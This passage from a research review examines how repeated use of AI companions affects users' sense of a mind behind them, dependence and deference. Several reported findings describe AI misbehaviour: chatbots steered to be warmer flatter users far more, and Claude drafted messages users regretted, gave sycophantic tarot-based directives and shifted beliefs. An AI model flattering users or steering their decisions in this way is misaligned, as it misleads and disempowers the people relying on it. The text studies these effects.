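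This result is consistent with the fourth prediction but supports it only weakly. The margins of error reach about five percentage points either way, so a small effect could have gone undetected. Scuba diving is also very different from resigning, and a brief video doesn't create the presence that a month of conversation might. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) similarly finds little direct evidence in the wider literature that seeing a chatbot as human makes people more open to changing their beliefs.

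The evidence on practice is mixed even before considering trials of repeated use. *Technological folie à deux* reports that heavier users of companion chatbots attribute more consciousness to ChatGPT, and *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* cites a similar link with familiarity. But the causation may run the other way, because people who sense a mind in a chatbot have more reason to keep using it. In Chen and colleagues' second study, people who had watched the companion video gave lower ratings of cognitive capacities if they had already worked through the questions (5.41 versus 5.83), perhaps because they had just seen so many bad answers. Practice could therefore reduce perceived agency when it exposes a model's mistakes and increase it when it consists of comforting chats.

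Measuring this requires asking about experience and belief separately. In their trial, Kirk and colleagues asked people how conscious AI seems in conversation and whether it really is conscious. How conscious it seemed correlated only weakly with answers to the other consciousness questions (about 0.3).

The nearest evidence on outside checks comes from the end of Yun and colleagues' study, when they showed the volunteers Day's hidden instructions and the profile it had built of each of them. Some felt more in control, while others were disenchanted. Yun and colleagues didn't test whether either group would have followed less of Day's advice.

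### The study nobody has done

No published study appears to have given AI users an absorption questionnaire or any of the measures from the prayer research. Buck and Maheux (2026) come closest in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, which reports a survey on how psychosis risk relates to AI use, but psychosis risk is a different trait from absorption. Treasure uses Luhrmann's idea of porosity to interpret what people say online but doesn't measure porosity. The analogy between prayer and AI companions therefore rests on indirect evidence, mostly interviews and experiments designed to answer other questions.

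This gap is serious because the predicted link with absorption best distinguishes Luhrmann's account from its rivals. Attachment could also make perceived agency grow over a month. If people follow AI advice because it seems competent, how human the AI seems should not affect them, and they should change their minds when a friend points out an error. Neither explanation gives a particular reason to expect perceived agency to grow more in people who are prone to absorption, such as those who get lost in music.

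A researcher could recruit people who have never used an AI companion, measure their absorption, porosity, loneliness and attachment style, and then randomly assign them to a month of either personal conversation or practical tasks with the same model. The Berkman Klein Center's *Sacred and/or Synthetic?* (2026) cites an OpenAI figure of more than 70 million requests about religion a week, so religious users would be easy to find. If absorption predicted nothing after controlling for loneliness and attachment style, the researcher would have little reason to prefer a theory of prayer to one of attachment.

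## Measuring what repeated use does to perceived agency and dependence

If practice affects users of AI companions the way Luhrmann thinks it affects people who pray, they should have a stronger sense that the companion is someone after a month than after a few days. In the trial that comes closest to testing this, Kirk and colleagues had the 2,028 UK adults from their survey talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, and controlled how relationship-seeking its behavior was with each of them. The trial is also useful evidence on dependence because the researchers tracked whether people kept enjoying the chatbot and whether they came to want it more.

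### A dial for warmth

Written instructions normally set a companion's persona, but they are hard to adjust in small steps, and a user can override them. Kirk and colleagues simulated users asking a chatbot mid-conversation to act more like a tool or more like a close friend. Models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking.

Kirk and colleagues adjusted how relationship-seeking a language model was by changing its activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers compute from text before it produces the next word. They assembled thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one distant, and used them to calculate another list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding this vector to the activations at a middle layer made the model warmer and more relationship-seeking, while subtracting it made the model formal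 and impersonal. Using half of the vector had a weaker effect. Each person in the trial got one of five settings: two cold, one neutral and two warm.

In a preliminary study, 297 people rated the model as steadily more relationship-seeking at warmer settings, and almost as coherent. But the warmer settings also made the model flatter people more. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a very cold setting to 89% at a very warm one, both slightly more extreme than any in the trial. People may therefore have responded to the warm versions partly because the chatbot agreed with them.

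The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss personal and emotional matters or to debate UK policy, and gave half of them a chatbot that remembered earlier chats. People rated the chatbot after each conversation, which lasted five to ten minutes, and answered questions about their relationship with it every Friday. About 91% of participants stayed until the end.

A separate group of 1,506 adults had a single session and answered a follow-up survey a month later. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to the five settings within each group, but not to a single session or a month of sessions. Any difference between the two groups could therefore come from who joined each study.

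The chatbot was Llama 3.1 70B, because steering requires access to a model's internals and Meta had released this one openly. It is much weaker than the assistants people use now. A more capable model might seem more like a person, or its users might come to treat it as a tool sooner, so the effects may not be exactly the same size with current assistants.

### Does the sense of someone there grow?

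Kirk and colleagues' main comparison sets the two warm settings against the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What people reported | Warm compared with cold | Change over the month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI is more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | No significant trend after the first Friday |
| It understands me and is aware of what I think or feel | +10.3 | Fell in all versions, faster in warm ones |
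| AI seems conscious when I talk to it | +11.0 | Asked only at the end |
| AI really is conscious | +4.9 | Asked only at the end |
| It is engaging | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| I am sad that this week's conversations are over | +6.0 | Rose in all versions, faster in warm ones |
| It is helpful | +0.2 (no clear difference) | Gap stayed about the same |

The shift from tool towards friend was one of the largest effects in the trial, although people on average still placed the chatbot nearer the tool end. The shift had appeared by the first Friday and didn't grow significantly afterwards. This fits better with the idea that people respond socially to anything that talks warmly than with slow training like the Vineyard's, where newcomers needed six or nine months. But people had already had five conversations by that Friday, so the trial would have missed any growth earlier in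 the week. A rating after the first chat would have helped detect it.

The questions about understanding come closer to measuring presence, since one is about whether the AI seemed aware of what the person was thinking or feeling. Scores on these questions fell by about 1.7 points a week. This is evidence against the prediction that perceived agency grows with practice, and it is hard to dismiss because participants talked to the chatbot every day and half of them told it about their own lives.

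Beliefs about consciousness look more like a result of repeated use. People who used warm chatbots for a month were 4.9 points more inclined to think that AI really is conscious, though most still thought it isn't. Among people who had a single session, the difference was 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance. But the single-session group answered a month after their only chat, while the others answered at the end of their last session. One warm conversation might have the same effect, which then wears off. To find out, the researchers would need to question both groups equally soon after their final chat.

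If the month of use did change people's belief in conscious AI, it worked differently from prayer. Luhrmann's volunteers already believed that God communicated with them, and practice made him feel more like a person. Kirk and colleagues' volunteers felt less understood by their own chatbot as the weeks passed, yet those with warm versions ended up somewhat more inclined to believe in conscious AI.

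People could tell whether the chatbot remembered them (they scored it 84 with memory and 33 without), but memory moved their ratings only three points towards "friend" and didn't make the chatbot more likeable. Some of the feeling of being known comes from tone, since warm chatbots without memory still seemed 13 points more personalised than cold ones.

People who already have an AI companion bring expectations to a new chatbot. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 users of Replika or Character.AI and then had 110 of them chat once a week with a plain chatbot. Its only instructions were to be an AI companion, listen, and keep its replies short. After the first chat, people rated its agency, meaning its capacity to think, plan and act, only 0.15 points below their own companion's on a seven-point scale. The gap widened to 0.55 in the second week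 and narrowed to 0.27 by the fourth. Ratings of its capacity to feel stayed almost a point lower throughout.

This could be kindling, in which someone used to sensing an agent in one chatbot soon senses one in another. Some people may also just rate everything generously. Hwang and colleagues had no comparison group of people new to companions, which would have helped separate these explanations. Only 84 participants were left in the fourth week, so part of the recovery may have come from less impressed participants dropping out.

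Guingrich and Graziano studied which people see an AI companion as human. In their three-week trial, 78 people chatted with Replika for at least ten minutes a day and another 77 played word games such as Wordle. People who wanted company more saw Replika as more human, and this link was already present after a week. People who began the trial thinking that AI has some agency also saw Replika as more human. Loneliness made no difference, which counts against the theory that people see a mind in a companion because they lack human company. Some people also attributed human qualities to the word games, so even a fairly high score for human qualities doesn't necessarily mean that someone senses a person.

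Guingrich and Graziano measured openness to experience, a personality trait related to absorption, and it wasn't a significant predictor. They didn't measure absorption itself. With 78 people and 29 possible predictors, this result is only a faint hint that absorption may matter less for companions than for prayer.

The way people describe their chatbot hardly changes over a year. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Among the 331 who still used chatbots, the share who described theirs as a supportive companion rose from 40% to 42%, while the share who called it a tool, assistant or system fell from 44% to 41%. Some people gave more than one description.

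The same survey does offer some evidence that repeated use matters. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start used them more for companionship a year later, even after Zhang and colleagues accounted for their initial companionship use. Intensive use may have caused this, or whatever led people to use chatbots intensively may also have led them to use chatbots for companionship.

### Wanting more while liking less

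Psychologists distinguish liking something, which is the pleasure it brings, from wanting it, which is the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but in some addictions people crave a drug they no longer enjoy much. Ana would show a mild version of this if the evening chats had started to bore her but she felt worse each time she had to miss one.

Kirk and colleagues found signs of such a split. In the first session, people rated warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points because the warm ones had become less engaging and the cold ones more so. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by about two points a week, and more steeply with warm chatbots. People who had used warm chatbots repeatedly also rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 5.8 points higher than those who had used cold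 ones. Among people who had only one session, warmth made no clear difference to this likelihood a month later.

Waning excitement isn't a bad sign in itself, since old friends are less exciting than new ones but people miss them more. Kirk and colleagues respond that a deepening friendship should also make people feel increasingly understood, and in their trial that feeling declined.

The study's measure of wanting is weaker. It is one question about feeling sad that the week's conversations were over, and reported sadness rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. They may have been reacting to the ending without having come to need the chatbot. They were also paid, and 93% said they enjoyed the study, so some may have been sorry that the study itself was over. A better measure would ask people midway through the month how much they had missed the chatbot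 over a weekend.

The researchers also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end they told people that the servers were about to shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot, which took extra unpaid time, or leave. 44% said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high as among people who had met the chatbot only once. But on average, people said goodbye to warm and cold chatbots about equally often. At the coldest setting, 16% of those who said goodbye felt more negative towards the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2% to 4% at the other settings. Some people presumably said goodbye out of politeness and got a cold reply.

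Guingrich and Graziano's results point the other way. Four weeks after their trial ended, they asked people whether they had kept up their daily task. Only 14 of the 65 Replika users who replied had done so, compared with 40 of the 65 Wordle players. Wordle is unusually easy to keep up, and the Replika users had been recruited to use the app and hadn't sought it out themselves. Even so, Guingrich and Graziano asked what people had done, whereas Kirk and colleagues asked what people intended to do, and someone can sincerely expect to want a companion again but never open the app.

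Results from earlier trials are just as mixed. Guingrich and Graziano describe one by Croes and Antheunis in which 118 people chatted seven times with Mitsuku, a much simpler program than today's language models, and liked it less and confided in it less over time. In a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, people who used modern chatbots for social and emotional conversation became more attached to them but not more dependent on them. Fang and colleagues followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks and found slightly more emotional dependence among those who spent longer on it. The study didn't control how long people spent, so dependence may have led people to use ChatGPT for longer.

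Reliance also depends on the subject of conversation. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, talking about personal and emotional matters raised the reliance score by 8.6 points compared with debating policy, whereas a warm chatbot raised it by only 2.7 points compared with a cold one. Part of the gap between topics comes from how reliance is scored, because policy debates give people less advice to act on. That doesn't explain as well why the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth.

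### From one in 23 to people per thousand

Averages can hide a minority who are doing badly, so Kirk and colleagues also sorted people individually. They fitted one trend line to each person's liking and another to the person's sadness at the end of each week. For 23% of people, liking fell while sadness rose, which the researchers call the dependency pattern. Both rose for 45%, both fell for 18%, and liking rose while sadness fell for 14%.

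The pattern was more common with warm chatbots. There was one extra case for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, or about 43 per 1,000. The difference was larger between people who discussed emotional matters with a warm chatbot, which is closest to using a companion, and people who debated policy with a cold one. There, it was one extra case for every 11 people, or about 91 per 1,000.

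These cases add to a high starting rate. Based on the published odds ratios, about 25% of people showed the pattern with warm chatbots and 21% with cold ones. In the comparison that combines warmth and topic, the shares were about 27% and 18%. Most people who showed the pattern with a warm chatbot would probably have shown it with a cold one too. A company that reports "a quarter of our users show signs of dependency" would therefore tell us very little without a comparison group.

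The pattern also depends only on the direction of the two trends, so a small change in each is enough. If Ana's liking falls from 70 to 68 and her sadness rises from 20 to 23, she fits the pattern. Because liking fell on average for warm chatbots and rose for cold ones, more users of warm chatbots would meet the falling-liking half of the definition even if warmth had no effect on how much they wanted to continue. Some of the 43 extra cases may reflect only novelty wearing off.

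Kirk and colleagues call the one-in-23 figure a "number needed to harm", a standard term in epidemiology, but they didn't find that these people were harmed. Across the trial, warm and cold chatbots led to the same emotional health and no clear difference in social health. People who discussed emotional matters finished with very slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who debated policy.

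Kirk and colleagues also estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already warmer than the cold chatbots in this comparison, about halfway between their neutral and moderately warm settings. Attachment peaked at the moderately warm setting and was lower at the warmest, where people seem to have found the chatbot overbearing. A company that made a typical assistant a little warmer would therefore probably add fewer than 43 cases per 1,000, and making it extremely warm might not add more than that.

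### Going without

Dependence should be easiest to see when people have to do without the AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants. They randomly assigned about half to stop for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

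The people who stopped for two weeks were in no worse an emotional state than the other group and spent as much time working. Compared with the other group, they became slightly less lonely, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. Of those who finished the study, 81% stopped for the full 14 days. On this evidence, the average user in the trial wasn't dependent.

However, Zhao and colleagues accepted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Anyone who felt unable to go two weeks without it had good reason to decline. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3% of the conversations the researchers collected dealt with relationships or personal reflection. Repeating the trial with people who talk to a companion every night would be a much stronger test, though the researchers would have to plan for some participants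 reacting badly to losing access.

Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but how many hours they used it each day made no difference. They may have gradually made AI part of their routines, or early adopters may differ from later ones in some other way.

Some participants' comments are relevant to the prediction that outside checks limit deference. About 8% of those who stopped for two weeks said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help or company they would otherwise have got from AI. If Ana stops asking a chatbot about her boss, she may again ask people who could spot bad advice. Two weeks after the trial, the people who had stopped for longer also reported a greater sense of autonomy, by 0.18 standard deviations. This difference hadn't appeared at the end of the two-week break, and nearly a third of the original participants didn't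 answer the later survey, so the result needs repeating.

Other people lose a companion without choosing to. Kirk and colleagues cite research and press reports on users who mourned when an app called Soulmate shut down in 2023, and on users who were distressed when an update that year made their Replika refuse sexual advances. Users reacted in similar ways when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. This is better evidence of a bond than anything in the trials, because these people grieved for one particular companion even though many other chatbots were available. But it comes mostly from people who posted online or spoke to researchers and journalists, so it doesn't show how many other users weren't upset. A company planning an update could estimate this by surveying a random sample of users before and after it.

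### Loneliness over a longer period

A month may be too short for harm to appear. In Zhang and colleagues' year-long survey, people whose use stayed high reported lower well-being at the end, and less time with others in person accounted for most of the link. The effects were small, about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations along each path. The same follow-up survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and final well-being, so the study can't establish which changed first. People may well turn to Character.AI because they have lost touch with friends.

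Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries, which suggests that lonely people are more likely to seek company from chatbots and that doing so may leave them lonelier later. Zhao and colleagues' trial makes the later increase in loneliness more plausible as an effect of chatbot use, because random assignment rules out the possibility that less lonely people chose to stop using chatbots.

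*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), an earlier paper from Zhang's team published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August, helps to identify which users fare worst. According to Stanford University (2026), intense chatbot use was linked to lower well-being among people with small social networks, especially those who used chatbots mainly for companionship. Users who were more willing to share sensitive personal information also tended to have lower well-being, whereas confiding in other people is usually linked to higher well-being. This may mean that confiding in a chatbot doesn't help, but people who are already going through something difficult, such as a divorce, also have more to confide.

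### Attachment, addiction or neither

A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* concludes that the 12 studies it covers don't establish true attachment or addiction. Both words have stricter meanings in psychology than in ordinary conversation. Attachment is a bond with a particular figure whom someone seeks out when frightened or upset, relies on for security and finds it painful to lose. Addiction involves losing control over a behaviour and continuing it despite serious harm.

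The trials fall well short of showing addiction. Kirk and colleagues say displacement may describe their results better, meaning that chatbot use takes time from things that would do people more good. They didn't measure whether anyone had tried to stop and failed. The review's conclusion about attachment describes the trials fairly but may be too cautious about grieving users, some of whom do seem to meet much of the strict definition. Nobody knows how common such users are.

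Questionnaires with a low threshold for dependence make the problem look bigger. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 chatbot users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence. That category is too broad to be useful for identifying which users need help.

Longer studies don't necessarily show how people change along the way. RC Trust's *Only time will tell* describes a review by Pi and Hunter of 17 longitudinal studies of AI companionship, few of which did more than compare the start with the end. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University team that is reading court documents from cases of alleged harm to see how the relationships developed, and simulating conversations between chatbots and artificial users. Court cases may reveal warning signs that a four-week trial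 would miss, but they only include relationships that ended badly, so the team will also need to check how often the same signs appear in users who are fine.

Someone judging a particular product can already ask better questions than whether users are sad to log off. They could ask whether users have tried and failed to cut down, whether users are losing sleep or missing work, and whether another chatbot or a phone call to a friend would do just as well.

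## Recognising deference in real conversations

Some people tell an AI that it knows better than they do, or ask its permission before going to bed. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs of such deference. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so the team could study ordinary use without relying on surveys or recruiting volunteers.

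### How the search worked

The researchers took a random sample of conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had language models, not people, read them.

First, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations that were plainly technical work or factual questions, and those in which the user meant harm. It was told to keep anything doubtful. That left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the sample. In a check on 5,000 other conversations, this step discarded about 12% of those with a full rating of moderate or severe on at least one scale, so the search missed some relevant cases.

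Next, a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation on seven scales, from none to severe. One scale, which Sharma and colleagues call authority projection, covers users who treat the AI as a superior whose guidance is definitive.

| Level | How the user treats the AI | Sample phrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | As a tool or an equal | "That's an interesting take, but I disagree" |
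| Mild | Occasionally as the authority on a particular subject | "You're the expert on this" |
| Moderate | Regularly as having better judgement than their own | "You know better than me" |
| Severe | As a master, parent or divine being | "I submit to your wisdom completely" |

A conversation counts only if the user writes something like this. The rating instructions exclude someone who asks for help with decisions 20 times but never calls the AI's judgement superior. If Ana asked her companion every evening what to do about her job, and did whatever it told her, she would score zero for authority projection as long as she never explained why. It's reasonable to count only what people write, because a transcript doesn't contain their motives. But the scale therefore misses people who defer without saying so, and it can count people who say they defer but don't.

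Three more scales cover attachment, reliance on the AI to get through the day, and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis or a bereavement. The researchers call these and authority projection "amplifying factors" because they expected all four to make harm more likely without being harmful in themselves.

The last three scales cover the ways a conversation can disempower someone, by which the researchers mean leaving them with false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really theirs, or actions that don't fit their values. The companion could distort Ana's beliefs by assuring her that her boss is definitely planning to fire her. It could distort her value judgements by declaring that leaving would be selfish, if she accepted this without asking herself what she owes her team. It could distort her actions by writing a furious resignation letter that she sends word for word.

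Opus rated only the potential for each distortion, because a transcript rarely shows what someone values or what she did next. In conversations with moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user writing that she had sent the message and regretted it. The researchers then grouped similar conversations and had a model summarise each group. The phrases in these summaries illustrate what users wrote but aren't exact quotations.

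### What they found

Severe cases were rare. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common of the three kinds, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe vulnerability was more common, at about 1 in 300. Authority projection was much rarer than the other amplifying factors. The researchers sorted 539 conversations with moderate or severe levels of it, about 1 in 2,800 of the whole sample, compared with 4,150 conversations for attachment.

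These averages understate the risk in personal conversations. About 40% of the sample concerned software development, where fewer than 1% of conversations had moderate or severe potential for any distortion. For relationships and lifestyle, the figure was about 8%. A single rate for a general assistant therefore mostly reflects people who don't use it as a companion.

In the 539 conversations, people most often treated the AI as an expert, mentor or adviser, and asked it about careers, relationships and other decisions. Users also fairly often treated it as their owner or master, calling it "Master" and themselves its servant or pet. Fewer people addressed it as a spiritual or divine being ("goddess", "Lord") or as a parent or partner ("Daddy", "husband"). Many users with moderate ratings still corrected the AI's mistakes or rejected some of its advice, which is closer to Pargament's collaborative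 style than to his deferring one.

In the severe groups, people asked permission for routine things, such as "may I sleep now". This is stronger evidence of authority than asking for advice, such as whether going to bed is a good idea, because asking permission treats the AI as entitled to refuse. Another group asked about nearly everything they did, including whether to shower or eat first, because they couldn't manage the day alone. The researchers classed this group under reliance. A product could have many users of one kind and few of the other.

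Among conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, users with more severe authority projection more often showed signs of having adopted a false belief or done something they regretted. Of the four amplifying factors, authority projection and attachment were most strongly linked to these signs. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent partners, exes or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and later wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

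Looking up to the AI was linked to harm but may not have caused it. The same model rated both from the same transcript, and users in longer conversations have more chances to write both "you know best" and "I regret it". People in crisis may also be more likely to write both. The researchers examined each amplifying factor on its own, so it's unclear how much of the link would remain among users who were equally vulnerable and talked for equally long.

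Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. About 80% got a thumbs up, and the share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. The thumbs-up rate was well below average when users showed signs of regretting what they had done, but above average when they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. A company that relied on ratings would therefore learn about drafted messages that backfired, but not about conspiracy theories that users had come to believe.

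The comparison is between different conversations, not between different replies to the same person, and people who come for reassurance may rate generously in general. It also concerns the potential for distortion, so it doesn't show whether people who call the AI "Master" are happier with it.

The researchers also tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which stand in for human raters during training, on 360 invented conversations in which the user invited a disempowering answer. Choosing the replies it scored highest didn't much change how common such answers were. So training of this kind may not make the problem worse, but a company can't count on it to fix it.

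Moderate and severe cases also became more common in the rated conversations over the year, especially from about June 2025. New models may have behaved differently, or people may have become more willing to confide in them. People may also have rated fewer technical conversations as the models made fewer technical mistakes. The researchers couldn't determine which explanation was right.

### How the measure goes wrong

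The second most common role in the 539 conversations was included by mistake, because these users had put themselves above the AI, for example by requiring Claude to call them "Master". Such conversations should be scored as none under the rating instructions, but Opus flagged them anyway. One summary of severe cases also includes 15 to 20 instances in which a phrase like "Problem solved, my master" appeared in code or in the AI's replies. These users were more likely to be programmers who had given their assistant a comic persona than people who had deferred to its judgement.

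Role-play causes similar errors. The instructions for distorted beliefs and for reliance exclude it, but those for authority projection don't mention it. The summaries of severe cases include creative role-play and "pet-play", in which someone acts as another's animal. A person who writes "I await your commands" in a fantasy game may never take the AI's advice on anything. But role-play and real deference can occur together, and some of the same groups included people who deferred to the AI about money and relationships. A reviewer should check whether the deference continues when the conversation turns to the user's actual life.

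Titles can also be misleading signs of deference. Some users in the mentor category called the AI "Sensei" or "Maestro", which are ordinary polite ways to address a teacher in Japanese and Spanish.

The search also missed cases, partly because Opus rated each conversation on its own. If Ana opens a new chat every evening to ask one question, she has hundreds of conversations a year that each look like harmless advice-seeking. Counting conversations also doesn't show how many people are involved. A rate of 1 in 2,800 could come from many users who each submitted to the AI once, or from a few who do so every day.

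Regret is especially easy to miss, because people have little reason to tell the chatbot about it. Someone who sends a drafted message and loses a friend may just close the app. The researchers found signs of regretted actions in 0.018% of conversations and of adopted false beliefs in 0.048%, and they treat both figures as minimums. They found no cases of harm through distorted value judgements. A case counted only if the user adopted a judgement, later disowned it and blamed the AI, all in one transcript, so we can infer very little from this about how often such harm happens.

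A person checked the ratings by scoring 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time, and authority projection was one of the more accurate scales. Being within one level is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. More importantly, the researchers chose to include many conversations that looked severe, so the check can't show how often Opus wrongly flags an ordinary one. With something this rare, even a very low false-alarm rate can produce more wrong flags than right ones.

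When deference is rare, most of the conversations a classifier flags can be false positives, even if it rarely makes mistakes. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 conversation in 10,000 contains the kind of deference a company is looking for. Its classifier detects 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other conversations. In a million conversations, it would catch 90 of the 100 real cases and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct. If the company counted every flag as a real case, it would think deference was about 11 times as common as it is.

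Detecting more of the real cases would barely help, because even if the classifier caught all 100, only 9% of its flags would be correct. To get half of them right, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 1 in 11,000. A screening step like the one Sharma and colleagues used can also help. If it removed 93% of conversations without losing any real cases, the classifier would wrongly flag only about 70 of the rest, and more than half of its flags would be correct. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because the conversations left after screening are the ones that look most like real cases.

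Even though only 8% of the flags are correct, they are useful for finding conversations that people should review, since people can feasibly read 1,090 conversations but not a million. But the company shouldn't act on the flags automatically. If it warned every flagged user about relying too much on AI, about 11 in 12 warnings would go to the wrong people.

### When deference isn't a mistake

Even a correct flag doesn't mean anything is wrong. Sharma and colleagues point out that children properly defer to their parents, patients treat doctors as authorities, and some adults choose relationships in which they give up control. They consider deference disempowering only if it leads a person to false beliefs, value judgements that aren't their own, or actions that go against their values.

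This is close to Raz's condition, that someone should do better by following an authority than by relying on her own judgement, but the two can give different results. Suppose the companion picks an evening class for Ana that suits her as well as one she would have picked herself. She isn't disempowered, but the companion didn't meet Raz's condition unless it saved her some worthwhile effort. Or suppose Ana values loyalty so highly that she would stay with an employer who cheats her. An AI that got her to leave might serve her better by Raz's standard while making her act against her values. Even then, Raz's concern for autonomy is a reason for the AI to show her the evidence and let her decide.

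A transcript rarely contains enough information to apply either test, because it doesn't show how the AI's earlier advice turned out and seldom shows what the user values. A reviewer can still look at the kind of choice involved. "You know better than me" is sensible when the user is asking whether two medicines interact, if the AI has a good record on such questions. It makes much less sense when the user is deciding whether to forgive a sister, since the AI can have no such record there.

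The severity levels don't distinguish reasonable deference from mistaken deference. The instructions call for higher ratings when the stakes are high, as in medicine and law, but people often have good reason to defer to an expert on these subjects. Severity is therefore a better guide to how much could go wrong than to whether the user is making a mistake.

### Chatbots built to give religious guidance

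Claude is a general assistant, and the users who called it "goddess" gave it that role themselves. The makers of some other chatbots present them in a religious role from the start. For *God(bots) and Authority*, Davis, Cotter and colleagues (2025) searched the web and two app stores for chatbots connected to a religious or spiritual tradition, and studied how their makers describe them. Their preliminary findings suggest that makers present these chatbots as three overlapping types: assistants, which are tools for the user; avatars, which speak as a particular religious figure; and angels, which supposedly have access to higher knowledge.

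These claims differ in how easily a user can check them. If an assistant quotes a verse, the user can look it up. The KQED podcast episode *AI Prophets and Spiritual Delusions* describes an app called Bible AI, which lets people choose an AI version of C. S. Lewis to guide their daily devotions. A user could compare its advice with Lewis's books, but Lewis never considered her particular problem. If a chatbot claims higher knowledge, she has nothing to check the claim against.

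Davis and colleagues count an AI as having spiritual authority if users might follow it when making important choices, or if it might meet their spiritual needs. This is much broader than authority in Raz's sense, since it would include a chatbot whose user finds its daily psalm comforting but never asks it for advice. The researchers also studied the makers' claims rather than users' behaviour, so we can't assume that people obey an "angel" more than an "assistant", especially since presenting a language model as a companion made no clear difference to how often people followed its answers in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

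Other chatbots draw on a religious tradition's texts. KQED mentions a Catholic one trained on the Vatican's public archives, Deen Buddy for the Quran, Gita GPT for Hindu scriptures, and BuddhaBot, which hundreds of monks were testing. Their developers say that specific training and stronger guardrails keep them from leading users astray, and a religious organisation considering one should ask for test results that support this. Training on scripture can help a chatbot quote it, but doesn't stop the chatbot from agreeing with whatever the user already wants. The KQED journalist Rachael Myrow notes that these systems are good at finding things in long texts, such as every mention of frogs in the Torah, and a woman who wants a verse in favour of leaving her husband could find one just as quickly.

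People who ask a general assistant about religion may expect it to be neutral, since it doesn't belong to a church. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models by telling each one that the user had belonged to one religion all their life and now felt drawn to another. They tried all 182 possible moves between 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics. GPT 5.4 scored every reply from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging), and its scores agreed closely with those of six people on a sample of 28 replies.

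None of the 20 models was equally encouraging about a religious conversion and its reverse. On average, they were more supportive of people who wanted to become Catholic, Bahá'í or Sikh than of people who wanted to leave those faiths. The opposite was true for atheism, agnosticism and the Jehovah's Witnesses. The pattern varied between models, and Grok 4.20 had the largest differences. No model openly urged anyone to convert.

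Israelsen and colleagues don't call this bias, because some differences may be justified. For example, some religions don't accept new members, and a model may reasonably mention that. Israelsen and colleagues also didn't measure whether the replies would change anyone's mind. But a user who asks only once can't tell that the reply would have been less warm about the opposite move. If she trusts the model because it seems to have no stake in the answer, as people do with oracles, she may give a slight tilt in its tone too much weight.

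### How users accept or resist the guidance

Some people turn to AI because they have nobody else to ask. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analyses Reddit discussions, including one in which a Buddhist asked a chatbot to translate the Heart Sutra, a short and difficult scripture. The Buddhist distrusted the group that the only nearby teachers belonged to, and so would "take AI over nothing". The paper reports more than 20 similar discussions. This is a modest sort of trust, because the Buddhist wanted help with a text and could compare the translation with published ones.

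Others gave the AI much more control. Sharma and colleagues describe one group who asked Claude to interpret dreams, signs and mystical experiences. Many of them dismissed human guides, although some still prayed or occasionally went to church. Another group had Claude interpret tarot cards before making decisions about careers, families and relationships. It gave instructions like "stop waiting" and "call tomorrow", and estimated likelihoods as percentages. Claude chose the meaning of the cards, and it could often infer from the conversation what the user hoped to hear. Because tarot can seem as impartial as the Azande's poison oracle, a sycophantic reading could look like an independent verdict.

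Users also resist deferring to AI companions. In the discussions that Huang and colleagues studied, people warned one another against letting an algorithm become a "yes man" and against treating a role-play app as a therapist. One person had been chatting so much that it affected their work, so they told their favourite character to hold them accountable, and it began sending them back to work when asked. Raz could accept this deference because the user chose the goal, limited the character's authority to one matter and could easily see whether the arrangement helped.

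KQED guest Miles Klee, a *Rolling Stone* writer, quotes a Buddhist chaplain who objects that getting religious insights from a chatbot takes people away from the communal side of faith, and so from other believers who might question what the chatbot says.

### Case reports of spiritual delusion

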